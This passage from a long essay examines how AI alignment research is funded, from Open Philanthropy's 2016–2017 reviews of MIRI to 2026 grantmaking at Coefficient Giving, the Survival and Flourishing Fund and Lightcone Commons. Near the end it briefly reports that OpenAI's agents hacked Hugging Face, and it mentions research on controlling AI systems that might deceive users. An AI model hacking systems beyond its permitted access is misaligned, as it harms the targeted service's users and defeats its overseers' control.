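Lewis asked why MIRI had sent such weak papers to a funder that doubted its technical ability. Soares replied that Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results, and that one of them was the incompatibility between the two methods. The reviewers instead received the two papers separately, and the papers were poorly suited to being read that way. MIRI had also submitted a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which a leading AI conference accepted. Soares had given that paper at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

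Soares called the outcome an honest miscommunication. He had meant that the papers were weak evidence about MIRI's output. Open Philanthropy thought he meant only that the outside reviews would be weak evidence, so it gave considerable weight to its advisors' reviews of the same papers.

Soares also blamed himself for the time Dewey had lost. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he thought MIRI believed, and Soares discovered that Dewey had misunderstood much of it. Soares concluded that he should have asked Dewey much sooner to explain MIRI's ideas back to him.

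### How to tell hidden progress from no progress

A bad review is weak evidence against research if good research would probably have received one too. Suppose outside reviewers had an 80% chance of being unimpressed if MIRI had made real progress, and a 95% chance if it had not. A bad review should then lower an evaluator's confidence that MIRI had made real progress only from 50% to 46%.

The advisors' opinion should count for more. Soares had given them a 45% to 50% chance of seeing good progress, on MIRI's own terms, in *Inductive Coherence* and *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. If they had a 50% chance of being unimpressed by real progress and a 90% chance of being unimpressed without it, their verdict should lower the same evaluator's confidence from 50% to 36%. The review took a lot of work but gave only a modest reason to doubt MIRI.

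MIRI could also use its explanation to dismiss any bad review. If a group can always say that outsiders lack the background, outsiders can't learn from reviews that it has failed. Other kinds of evidence could have helped. Researchers with no ties to MIRI might use its results to solve their own problems. Open Philanthropy could also have asked reviewers to explain MIRI's argument to MIRI's satisfaction before judging it. If those who passed were no more enthusiastic than the rest, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation for the bad reviews.

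MIRI could also have set itself targets with dates, and in one case it did. In 2015 Soares set what he called a very ambitious goal of developing a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and treats itself as separate from the world. A naturalized version would reason about a world that contains it. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) described several new theoretical frameworks but did not report reaching this goal. An outsider can check whether a target like this was met without any knowledge of logic, although missing a very ambitious target does not show that there was no progress.

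### Dewey's estimate and the 2017 renewal

In 2017 Dewey published an essay on his own view of Agent Foundations. He estimated that if the research reached maturity and researchers did little other alignment work, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. Because others would be doing such work, he lowered the estimate to about 10%. He was more hopeful about training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback, which fitted the way researchers already built AI.

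Dewey saw AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm for Agent Foundations as evidence against it. Other topics that MIRI had promoted, such as designing AI that accepts correction, had attracted university researchers, so MIRI's odd style and outsider status could not be the whole explanation. But he also knew of a counterexample, since few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a major advance in philosophy.

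He still wanted someone to pay for the research, because a 10% chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe is worth a good deal and few others would fund it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the agenda was more promising than it looked, and he was ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years but acted sooner, mainly because of one new review. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had read MIRI's work on logical induction and thought very highly of it. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about it. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety, and worried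 less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

Open Philanthropy and most of its advisors remained sceptical, but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is the reasoning behind hits-based giving, in which a funder backs many risky projects in the hope that a few large successes will make up for the failures. If the chance of an enormous success rises from 1% to 3%, the expected benefit triples, even though the project will still probably fail.

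The weight a funder should give one enthusiastic expert depends on how many experts it asked. Suppose an expert has a 20% chance of being enthusiastic if the research is valuable and a 5% chance if it is not. Enthusiasm from the only expert asked would raise an evaluator's confidence that the research is valuable from 50% to 80%. One enthusiastic expert and nine unimpressed ones would lower it from 50% to 46%. The 2017 reviewer deserved more weight than this example allows, because most of the 2016 panel had not seen logical induction. But Open Philanthropy did not publish the review or name the reviewer, so other donors could not judge it.

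Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favorable. He lost, and the money went to MIRI. The bet depended on the funder's opinion of MIRI, which was easier to determine than whether its research worked.

### Grants set by a committee

Starting in 2019, a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisors decided how much to give MIRI and several other large grantees. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, each member read material from the organizations, discussed it with the others and proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals. If four members proposed $1 million for a grantee and a fifth proposed $6 million, the grantee would get $2 million, rather than the $1 million it would get under majority rule. Averaging therefore let a single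 member change the size of a grant, whether that member had seen something the others missed or was mistaken.

MIRI's first grant under this system was $2,112,500 over two years, according to MIRI (2019). Open Philanthropy raised it to $2,652,500 that November (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019). In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $7,703,750, bringing its general support since 2016 to about $14.6 million.

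Open Philanthropy published less of its reasoning as its grants to MIRI grew. It explained the $500,000 grant in thousands of words, but the 2020 grant, 15 times as large, in a few sentences that referred to its earlier write-ups and the committee's judgment. It admitted that it oversaw these organizations less than it would like, and that other donors sometimes thought it had investigated them more deeply than it had. A donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did would have been relying mostly on the 2016 and 2017 reviews. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022.

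MIRI's research had meanwhile become harder to assess. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had said that renewing its support after two years would probably require a stronger and more easily evaluated case for Agent Foundations, impressive results from MIRI's new work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its research private by default. By then its main effort was a program, begun in 2017, to find an alternative to the methods behind deep learning that would be easier to understand and align. Soares acknowledged that outsiders would have to judge the program mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

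### MIRI's change of strategy

In December 2020 Soares announced that the 2017 program had "largely failed". He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. In 2018 he had written that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and in 2019 MIRI had reported steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results.

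This failure does not confirm the 2016 verdict, because the reviewers had examined Agent Foundations, which continued alongside the new program. It does show that MIRI's own sense of progress was unreliable, even though nobody understood the work better. MIRI's leaders recognized the failure and admitted it publicly, which counts against the suspicion that they would defend any project indefinitely. *Optimal Predictors*, one of the papers from 2016, had divided the reviewers, but a revised version appeared in the *Journal of Applied Logics* in 2020.

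In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. Its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of them had predicted. They were also surprised by how seriously politicians and the public took the danger. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. MIRI (2024) praised the team's work but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such research would produce significant results soon enough. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research as a whole "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

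In the discussion of a fundraiser by MIRI (2025), a MIRI employee, speaking personally, judged the team more favorably. The employee called Agent Foundations "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. The employee thought a later research push, in 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. A prospective donor had asked how MIRI could tell that its successes had achieved their goals and that those goals were worthwhile. The employee named successes but did not describe a way to measure them.

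### The 2016 judgments ten years later

The advisors' warning about deep learning is the easiest of the 2016 judgments to revisit. Half of the 20 years have passed, and the most capable AI systems use deep learning. Transformative AI now looks likely to arrive through deep learning well before 2036. MIRI's researchers expected something similar in autumn 2023, when MIRI polled most of them and their median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) was nine years.

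But the advisors had said only that Agent Foundations was unlikely to be useful if deep learning succeeded, not that deep learning would succeed. The test of that claim is whether the research has helped to make deep learning systems safer, and the evidence so far favors the advisors. The employee who called the program a slam dunk credited it with influencing how people think about agency, but named no AI system that it had made safer. MIRI's leaders gave up on the team because AI might advance too quickly for such research to matter, which is much the same reason the advisors had given in 2016. The advisors could still turn out to be wrong, since ideas can take decades to find a use, but that would probably be too late for MIRI's purpose.

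Soares believed that basic research could change which kind of AI came first, but MIRI spent several years looking for an alternative to deep learning and did not find one. His other belief, that nobody can safely align smarter-than-human AI without understanding how it reasons, remains untested, and the success of deep learning makes the question more urgent.

The judgment about progress is harder to check. Logical induction impressed at least one leading researcher, and a journal accepted *Optimal Predictors*, so the phrase "an unsupervised graduate student" may have understated the quality of the work. But Open Philanthropy had more doubt about the work's relevance than its quality, and publication and praise are evidence of quality.

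Open Philanthropy had also judged Agent Foundations less promising than other research, and that comparison depends on how well the alternatives work. AI companies now routinely train their systems on human feedback, much as Dewey hoped, but nobody knows whether such methods will keep working on systems much more capable than people. MIRI expects them to fail, but their failure would not show that Agent Foundations deserved the $1.5 million a year, because MIRI's own leaders came to doubt that it would produce results in time.

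## How AI alignment funders choose grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spends far more on AI safety than it did when it reviewed MIRI, and it decides much faster. Its grants for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. This growth was faster than its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had expected in March, when he warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026.

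Other published totals differ because they cover different work. Berger's letter gives $157 million for 2025, which covers only the technical safety team. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts all of Coefficient's AI safety giving that year at over $400 million.

The figures for other funders are rougher. Some are extrapolated from half a year, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another.

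| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and Cari Tuna | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
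| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform shared by several donors | None | $20 million |

Coefficient Giving calls its dollar figures a proxy for how many promising opportunities it is finding. This proxy is weak because a funder could also spend more by lowering its standards.

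### From first contact to approval

In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization that will expand what Coefficient calls rigorous alignment research. The grant is Coefficient's largest for AI safety, and nearly as much as it committed to the whole field in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. In a 2018 paper, he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Christiano and Amodei had judged MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy in 2016.

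According to 80,000 Hours, a grant usually starts when a grantmaker goes looking for it. Grantmakers meet people at conferences, publish requests for proposals, or read new research and ask the researchers what they would do with a million dollars. They also think of organizations that ought to exist and look for founders. Coefficient Giving considers finding founders part of its work, and has started Project Tailwind to find people who could lead ambitious new AI safety projects.

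The grantmaker then investigates whether the project would matter if it succeeded and whether the applicants can carry it out. A new organization such as Resolution has no track record, so grantmakers rely heavily on their assessment of its leader and plan. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, so grantmakers also talk to the applicants' former colleagues and to experts with no stake in the project. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looked for the quickest reason to reject each proposal, which left more time for the strongest ones.

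The funder then sets the grant's conditions. It can let the grantee spend the money freely, pay for only part of the work, or promise more if the grantee reaches certain milestones. Milestones are especially useful for a grant the size of Resolution's, because the funder can stop paying if the early work is disappointing.

Finally, the investigator writes up the case for approval. In 2026, Coefficient changed its process so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It also shortened its investigations and dropped steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above its standard. Resolution's $160 million grant was not typical, so more people may have had to approve it.

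The new process can be very quick. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after their first conversation. He will set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. In 2016, one Open Philanthropy employee spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda. Tsimerman's proposal was easier to assess, because his reputation was easy to check and attracting mathematicians is a simpler aim to judge than MIRI's theory was.

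### Heuristics and gut feeling

AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on "personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with your peers" and on how similar grants turned out, according to 80,000 Hours. Funders in some other fields estimate how much good each dollar will do.

80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and used to employ the guide's author, who interviewed several Coefficient staff. These ties are a reason to discount the guide's enthusiasm about what grants achieve, but they make the remark about gut feeling more credible, since a friendly writer had little reason to invent it.

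Gut feeling can be reliable when people regularly learn whether they were right. A manager who hires fifty people finds out which ones did well, and 80,000 Hours treats a good hiring record as a sign that someone would make a good grantmaker. But it is easier to see whether someone performs well in a job than whether a research program will make future AI systems safer.

Asking other grantmakers about an applicant helps only if they have independent information. If five grantmakers all heard about the applicant from the same former colleague, their agreement adds little to that colleague's opinion. This risk is greater in a small field, and one former grantmaker roughly estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time.

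Grantmakers use calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass. They later learn the answers, so they can get better at making these estimates.

### Hits-based giving

In hits-based giving, the funder expects most of its grants to fail, so one weak judgment matters less. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small funder, gives the example of a niche policy proposal that will probably be ignored but might influence national governments. The fund compares itself to a venture capital firm, which invests in many startups and profits from the few that succeed.

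Suppose a funder makes 50 grants of $1 million, and each has a 2% chance of producing $100 million of benefit and otherwise produces nothing. The expected benefit is $2 million per grant, so the strategy is good, but there is a 36% chance that all 50 grants fail.

A bad funder whose grants each had only a 0.5% chance of success would lose half its money on average, and would have a 78% chance of seeing 50 failures in a row. That is only about twice the good funder's chance.

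Alignment funders can see whether an organization has grown, but they have no measure of success as clear as a venture capitalist's sale of shares. Coefficient Giving, for example, cites its first grant to MATS, $250,000 in 2019 for a student side project that became a large training program. That growth shows that the grant helped bring people into the field, but not whether their research will prevent a catastrophe.

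Coefficient's larger grants make its giving less like a portfolio of many small bets. It has made most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. Besides the Resolution grant, these include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might deceive their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The money for the Resolution grant could fund 640 grants the size of the first one to MATS, but Coefficient does not have the staff to investigate 640 more.

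### Attempts to put a number on the benefit

Coefficient aims for a "social return on investment" of at least 2,000, which means that each dollar should do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income. On that assumption, a dollar given to someone who earns $500 a year does 100 times as much good as one given to someone who earns $50,000, and Coefficient's target is 20 times higher than that.

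Applying the target to AI alignment takes several more assumptions. Suppose the funder values a year of healthy life at $100,000, and an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, who would otherwise have lived another 40 healthy years on average. The loss would be

8 billion × 40 × $100,000 = $32 quadrillion

A $160 million grant has to do $320 billion of good to reach a return of 2,000. That is one hundred-thousandth of the loss the catastrophe would cause, so the grant has to reduce the chance of the catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points.

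To estimate whether a grant would do that, a funder could multiply four numbers:

risk removed = chance of catastrophe × chance the research succeeds × share of the risk that success removes × chance that nobody else would have paid for it

All the inputs below are invented. The second and third columns halve and double each number in the first.

| Input | Middle guess | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
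| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Chance the research succeeds | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance nobody else would pay | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Risk removed, in percentage points | 0.0025 | 0.00016 | 0.04 |

The middle guess comfortably exceeds the target, the low one falls short of it by a factor of six, and the high one exceeds it by a factor of 40. Few people could say with confidence that a 5% chance of success is right and 2.5% is wrong. The only firm numbers in the calculation are the size of the grant and the number of people alive. The chance of catastrophe and both numbers about the research are guesses. The last number is partly a guess too, though a funder can ask other donors about their plans.

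Open Philanthropy took a different approach in 2021. It tentatively estimated that it could reduce the risk of human extinction at a cost of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point of risk removed. This was a rough estimate of what its last and least effective dollars might achieve. At that price, $160 million should buy a reduction of 0.00008 percentage points, and even the low guess in the table is twice that. On these guesses, the grant would therefore miss the 2,000-fold target but meet the 2021 one.

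Such a calculation still helps people find where they disagree. If one person thinks the research has a 5% chance of success and another thinks it has a 0.1% chance, they can focus their discussion on that estimate.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process

Most funders try to reach one decision that the staff can agree on, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps its evaluators' opinions separate through a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each evaluator states how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. A program then lets the evaluators take turns giving money to the applicant for whom they value the next dollar most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

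Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $100,000 each and give it away in steps of $50,000. They score three projects as follows:

| Project | Ana: first, second and third $50,000 | Ben: first, second and third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 10, 8, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Testing | 7, 6, 5 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Training | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 3 |

Ana goes first and gives $50,000 to theory, which she scores at 10. Ben gives $50,000 to training. On her second turn, Ana scores a second $50,000 for theory at 8 and a first $50,000 for testing at 7, so she gives theory another $50,000. Ben gives his second $50,000 to training for the same reason. Theory and training end up with $100,000 each, and testing, the only project that both of them like, gets nothing.

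Averaging the scores would have given $150,000 to testing, $50,000 to theory and nothing to training. The fund prefers the result of its S-process, which it designed to favor projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, an approach that suits hits-based giving.

The first result is a draft. The evaluators discuss their disagreements, change their scores and run the program again. If Ben persuades Ana that a second $50,000 for theory is worth only 5, she gives that money to testing instead. The donors also score the evaluators, and these scores determine how much each evaluator gives away. The donors can also adjust the final grants.

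A funder that relies on the most enthusiastic evaluator tends to overrate proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its main track in 2026 has six evaluators and $10 million to $20 million. If all six are equally good judges and make independent errors, the highest of their scores will on average be too high by about 1.3 times the typical error. The bias matters less when the enthusiast knows something the others don't, but a funder can't tell from the scores alone whether that is the case.

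In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund partly corrected for this by splitting its evaluators into three tracks and adding a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an artificial evaluator based on the average of the real ones (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Each applicant receives the sum of what the three tracks and the artificial evaluator recommend.

Applicants can also benefit from asking for too much. An evaluator in an earlier round noticed that, by default, the program assumed the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the most an applicant says it could use. If that value starts at 10 and the evaluators' money runs out when it reaches 4, the applicant gets 60% of its stated maximum, which is $120,000 if it says it could use $200,000 and $240,000 if it says $400,000. Evaluators can adjust the curve if they notice the problem.

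Because the rounds take months, the fund also lets selected people make "speculation grants" in advance. In 2023 MATS received $885,000 this way. The fund's evaluators and those of a parallel program, Lightspeed Grants, recommended a total of about $346,000, and MATS kept the larger amount. The size of a grant can therefore depend heavily on who decides, though neither figure was necessarily wrong, since the evaluators may have expected other donors to help.

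### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that helped build the software for the S-process, opened a similar system to more donors in 2026. In *Lightcone Commons*, its chief executive, Habryka (2026), planned a round every three months and expected the first to give away $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other donors matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The platform had decided its first grants by November, according to Lightcone Commons.

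Donors and evaluators each rank the projects they would fund and set a maximum amount for each one. Donors can also list an evaluator and let that person choose. When two donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one donor is giving $3 million and would fund a project up to $100,000, while another is giving $1 million and would go up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000.

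Every donor would like someone else to pay first. The rule addresses this problem but does not remove the temptation to let others pay. If the second donor had left the project off the list, the project would still have received $100,000, all from the first donor. Lightcone Commons admits that the method is imperfect but considers it good enough.

No donor or evaluator can veto another's grant. The first evaluators included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and Habryka himself. Donors can read the evaluators' notes and watch recordings of their debates before committing money. Habryka suggests that donors spend about 10 hours if they do not already trust an evaluator, and about 50 if they want to pick projects themselves.

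Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors give on their advice, so someone who directs $2 million earns $40,000. This pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading donors and gives them no reason to recommend saving the money. A donor who watches a debate can see who argues well but may not find out who was right for many years.

Lightcone Commons requires less of its evaluators than the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. One of the older fund's organizers explained in the LessWrong discussion of *Lightcone Commons* that the fund asks evaluators to skim every application and write a note on each one they evaluate, and that an AI tool suggests improvements based on seven features of notes that were useful in the past. Habryka wants Lightcone Commons evaluators to be free to ignore most applications and to use AI however they like. According to the Lightcone Commons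 website, hardly any proxies reliably separate good grants from bad ones, and even fewer are hard to game.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute runs a more conventional program, the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 while Irving was its chief scientist. The institute published a list of research problems, invited proposals from around the world, due that September, and offered up to £1 million per project. A board of outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, advises the program. The institute announced the first 60 awards in February 2026, and by then the program had £27 million.

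A common deadline lets reviewers compare proposals with one another, and a published list of problems gives them a shared standard. Anyone can later check whether the projects made progress on those problems. But this process is slower. Applicants waited about five months between the deadline and the announcement, compared with Tsimerman's 12 days.

### Written criteria

Private AI safety funders have drawn criticism for ignoring methods that other foundations consider basic. In 2025 one critic, who had run an AI policy group, looked up the staff of five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. None of the five used written criteria to score most of its AI policy applications.

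The critic had spent five years helping about 30 US counties award grants for homelessness services. Reviewers scored each application under a published point system, which gave, for example, up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as the applicant had promised. Independent judges scored the criteria that could not be counted, and the counties published the rankings. The critic is not neutral, because the critic's own group had depended on AI safety donors and never learned what they expected it to achieve. But the complaint points to a practical problem, since grantees cannot aim for a goal that nobody has stated.

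Points work well for apartments because an apartment is close to the outcome the program wants. A points system for alignment research would have to reward papers, citations or meetings with officials, and applicants would soon produce more of them. US health departments already do something similar when they put writing required plans ahead of more urgent work. The critic's proposal allows for this by letting funders overrule the points if they explain why.

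Coefficient is also less informal than the criticism suggests. In 2025 its technical safety team published a detailed request for proposals in several research areas, which helped it make more than 200 grants that year. Applicants could learn from the list of topics what kind of work the team wanted, but not how good a proposal had to be.

### The case for speed

Coefficient's main argument for deciding quickly is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects a large increase in donations, and organizations need time to hire before they can use the money well. Delay can also prevent a project from starting. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organization. Both had other job offers, and she thought Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly.

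In less urgent cases, the loss from delay can be roughly estimated. If transformative AI is three years away and a project does the same amount of good each month until then, waiting a month loses 1/36 of the project's value, or about 3%. Another month of investigation is worthwhile if it improves the expected value of the decision by more than that, which it easily might for a $160 million grant to an organization that does not exist yet.

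The shortage of grantmakers is a stronger reason to keep investigations short. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, estimates that a new AI grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, or $2.5 million a month. A grantmaker who spends an extra month checking one grant therefore delays about $2.5 million in other grants. That delay is not worth it for a small grant, but it is minor relative to a grant of $160 million.

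Neither argument justifies avoiding written criteria. Before approving a grant, an investigator could spend an hour writing down what the grantee should have achieved in two years, how likely that is, and what would count as failure. The grantee would know what the funder expected, and the funder would learn which of its investigators make good predictions.

### Money and staff from AI companies

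Many of the people who fund alignment research have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures also invested. Their money supports four of the seven funders in the table at the start of this section, and Tallinn and Moskovitz are major donors to a fifth, Lightcone Commons. A sixth, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large part of OpenAI. The Alignment Project receives government money, but its backers also include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

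Staff also move between funders and AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy during the MIRI review, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Berger wrote that some people Coefficient tries to hire are also considering safety jobs at AI companies, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. A grantmaker who might want such a job later has a reason not to offend AI companies.

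The ties between alignment funding and AI companies will probably grow. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once Anthropic and OpenAI are both public. Anthropic went public in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. If their share prices fell, outside researchers could lose funding just as the companies came under pressure to cut their own safety work.

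These links do not show that any decision was biased. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Redwood Research helped investigate. Coefficient later recommended a much larger grant for Redwood, so it does fund scrutiny of a leading AI company. The case is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because OpenAI itself brought Redwood in and Moskovitz's 2021 investment was in OpenAI's main rival.

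Some funders have rules for conflicts of interest. In at least one round of the S-process, evaluators had to declare their ties to applicants and could not give money to those groups, though other evaluators could. This kind of rule works when an evaluator is friends with one applicant, but it helps much less when the donor has a stake in an AI company, because almost any alignment grant could affect the company's business. A better check would be to compare how often a funder approves projects that scrutinize Anthropic with how often it approves equally promising projects that scrutinize Anthropic's competitors. The funder would have to score proposals in writing before deciding on them.

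## Reviews of past AI alignment grants

AI alignment funders have published little about what their past grants achieved. One exception concerns the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 to 2026. In its later years, the grants were mostly for work on AI risk. The fund was part of EA Funds, which pools money from individual donors.

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed grants from November 2018 and April 2019, so the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. For each one, he ran only a brief search on Google and two online forums, hoping to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

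| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere gives a lower success rate, 30% to 40%. He had left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest. Counting those five as unsuccessful would lower the rate to 39% of grants and 33% of the money, which may explain his figure.

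The success rate depends heavily on the six grants with too little information to judge. These averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest.

| Treatment of the six grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 48% | 41% |
| Leave them out | 65% | 63% |
| Count them as successes | 74% | 76% |

Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information online as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Counting all six as failures is therefore probably too harsh, but successful projects are more likely to leave traces online, so leaving the six out is probably too generous.

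A grant can do as well as expected without making AI any safer. The fund gave $50,000 to a community center in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organizer told Sempere that the grant kept it open until 2020, after which it became financially independent. Sempere rated this "as successful as expected". He gave his top rating to a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, because the videos' average audience had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. He added that the videos' value depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which is hard to measure.

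Sempere found the overall result disappointing but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. One reader thought instead that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. The table can't be used to settle this because it counts a small success and an enormous one equally.

The most useful finding was that grantees who had already done similar work did much better. Readers can't check this, because Sempere kept most of his individual ratings private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks. EA Funds puts the fund's total at more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, so the review covers only about 3% of the grants and 2% of the money.

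### The fund's own reviews

The Long-Term Future Fund required progress reports from all its grantees, and it examined a grantee's work in detail if they asked for more money. Otherwise its managers reviewed past grants informally, mostly those that had been controversial or had gone especially well or badly. They said many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation.

The managers scored each proposal from −5 to +5. One of them hoped to use the scores to learn whether the fund should back projects that only one manager was excited about. The managers did not normally forecast what a grant would achieve. Another manager had found that writing a useful set of forecasts for his own organization took at least five to ten hours, which is a lot of work for a $30,000 grant.

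The fund closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* explains that EA Funds gave its successor a new name, the Transformative AI Fund, because the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. If so, Sempere's review is better evidence about the managers of 2018 and 2019 than about any fund donors can support now. Those managers included Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Commons.

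EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports on the new fund, including information on its impact. The new fund also relies on hits-based giving, so those reports will be useful only if they show how large the successes are.

### Open Philanthropy's look back at a 2015 grant round

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, invited proposals for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the round. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, it tried to separate what its money had added from what the whole round had produced.

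The institute funded 37 projects. About eight of them were below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

The institute also reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops from the round as a whole. Open Philanthropy concluded that its money had probably made little difference to these, since the round would have gone ahead anyway. It was also unsure whether all eight projects had depended on its contribution, because the institute might otherwise have funded some of them by giving other projects less.

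Open Philanthropy's influence on the selection can be traced through Dario Amodei, one of its advisors, who joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those received grants. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, thought the benefits justified the money but was less sure they justified the substantial time he had spent.

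The review's main concern was that some researchers had described work they would have done anyway as AI safety research. A grant for such work can add nothing, even if the project meets all its goals. Progress reports won't show this, since the work and the papers are real. To detect it, Open Philanthropy would have needed to compare the project with the researcher's earlier work and plans.

The reviewers were not independent. Lempel had worked on the round, and Daniel Dewey, who supplied many of the judgments, had helped the institute run it. The institute's staff also read the review before publication. Even so, Open Philanthropy reached unflattering conclusions. Its attempt to identify the projects its money had made possible is a good model for other funders.

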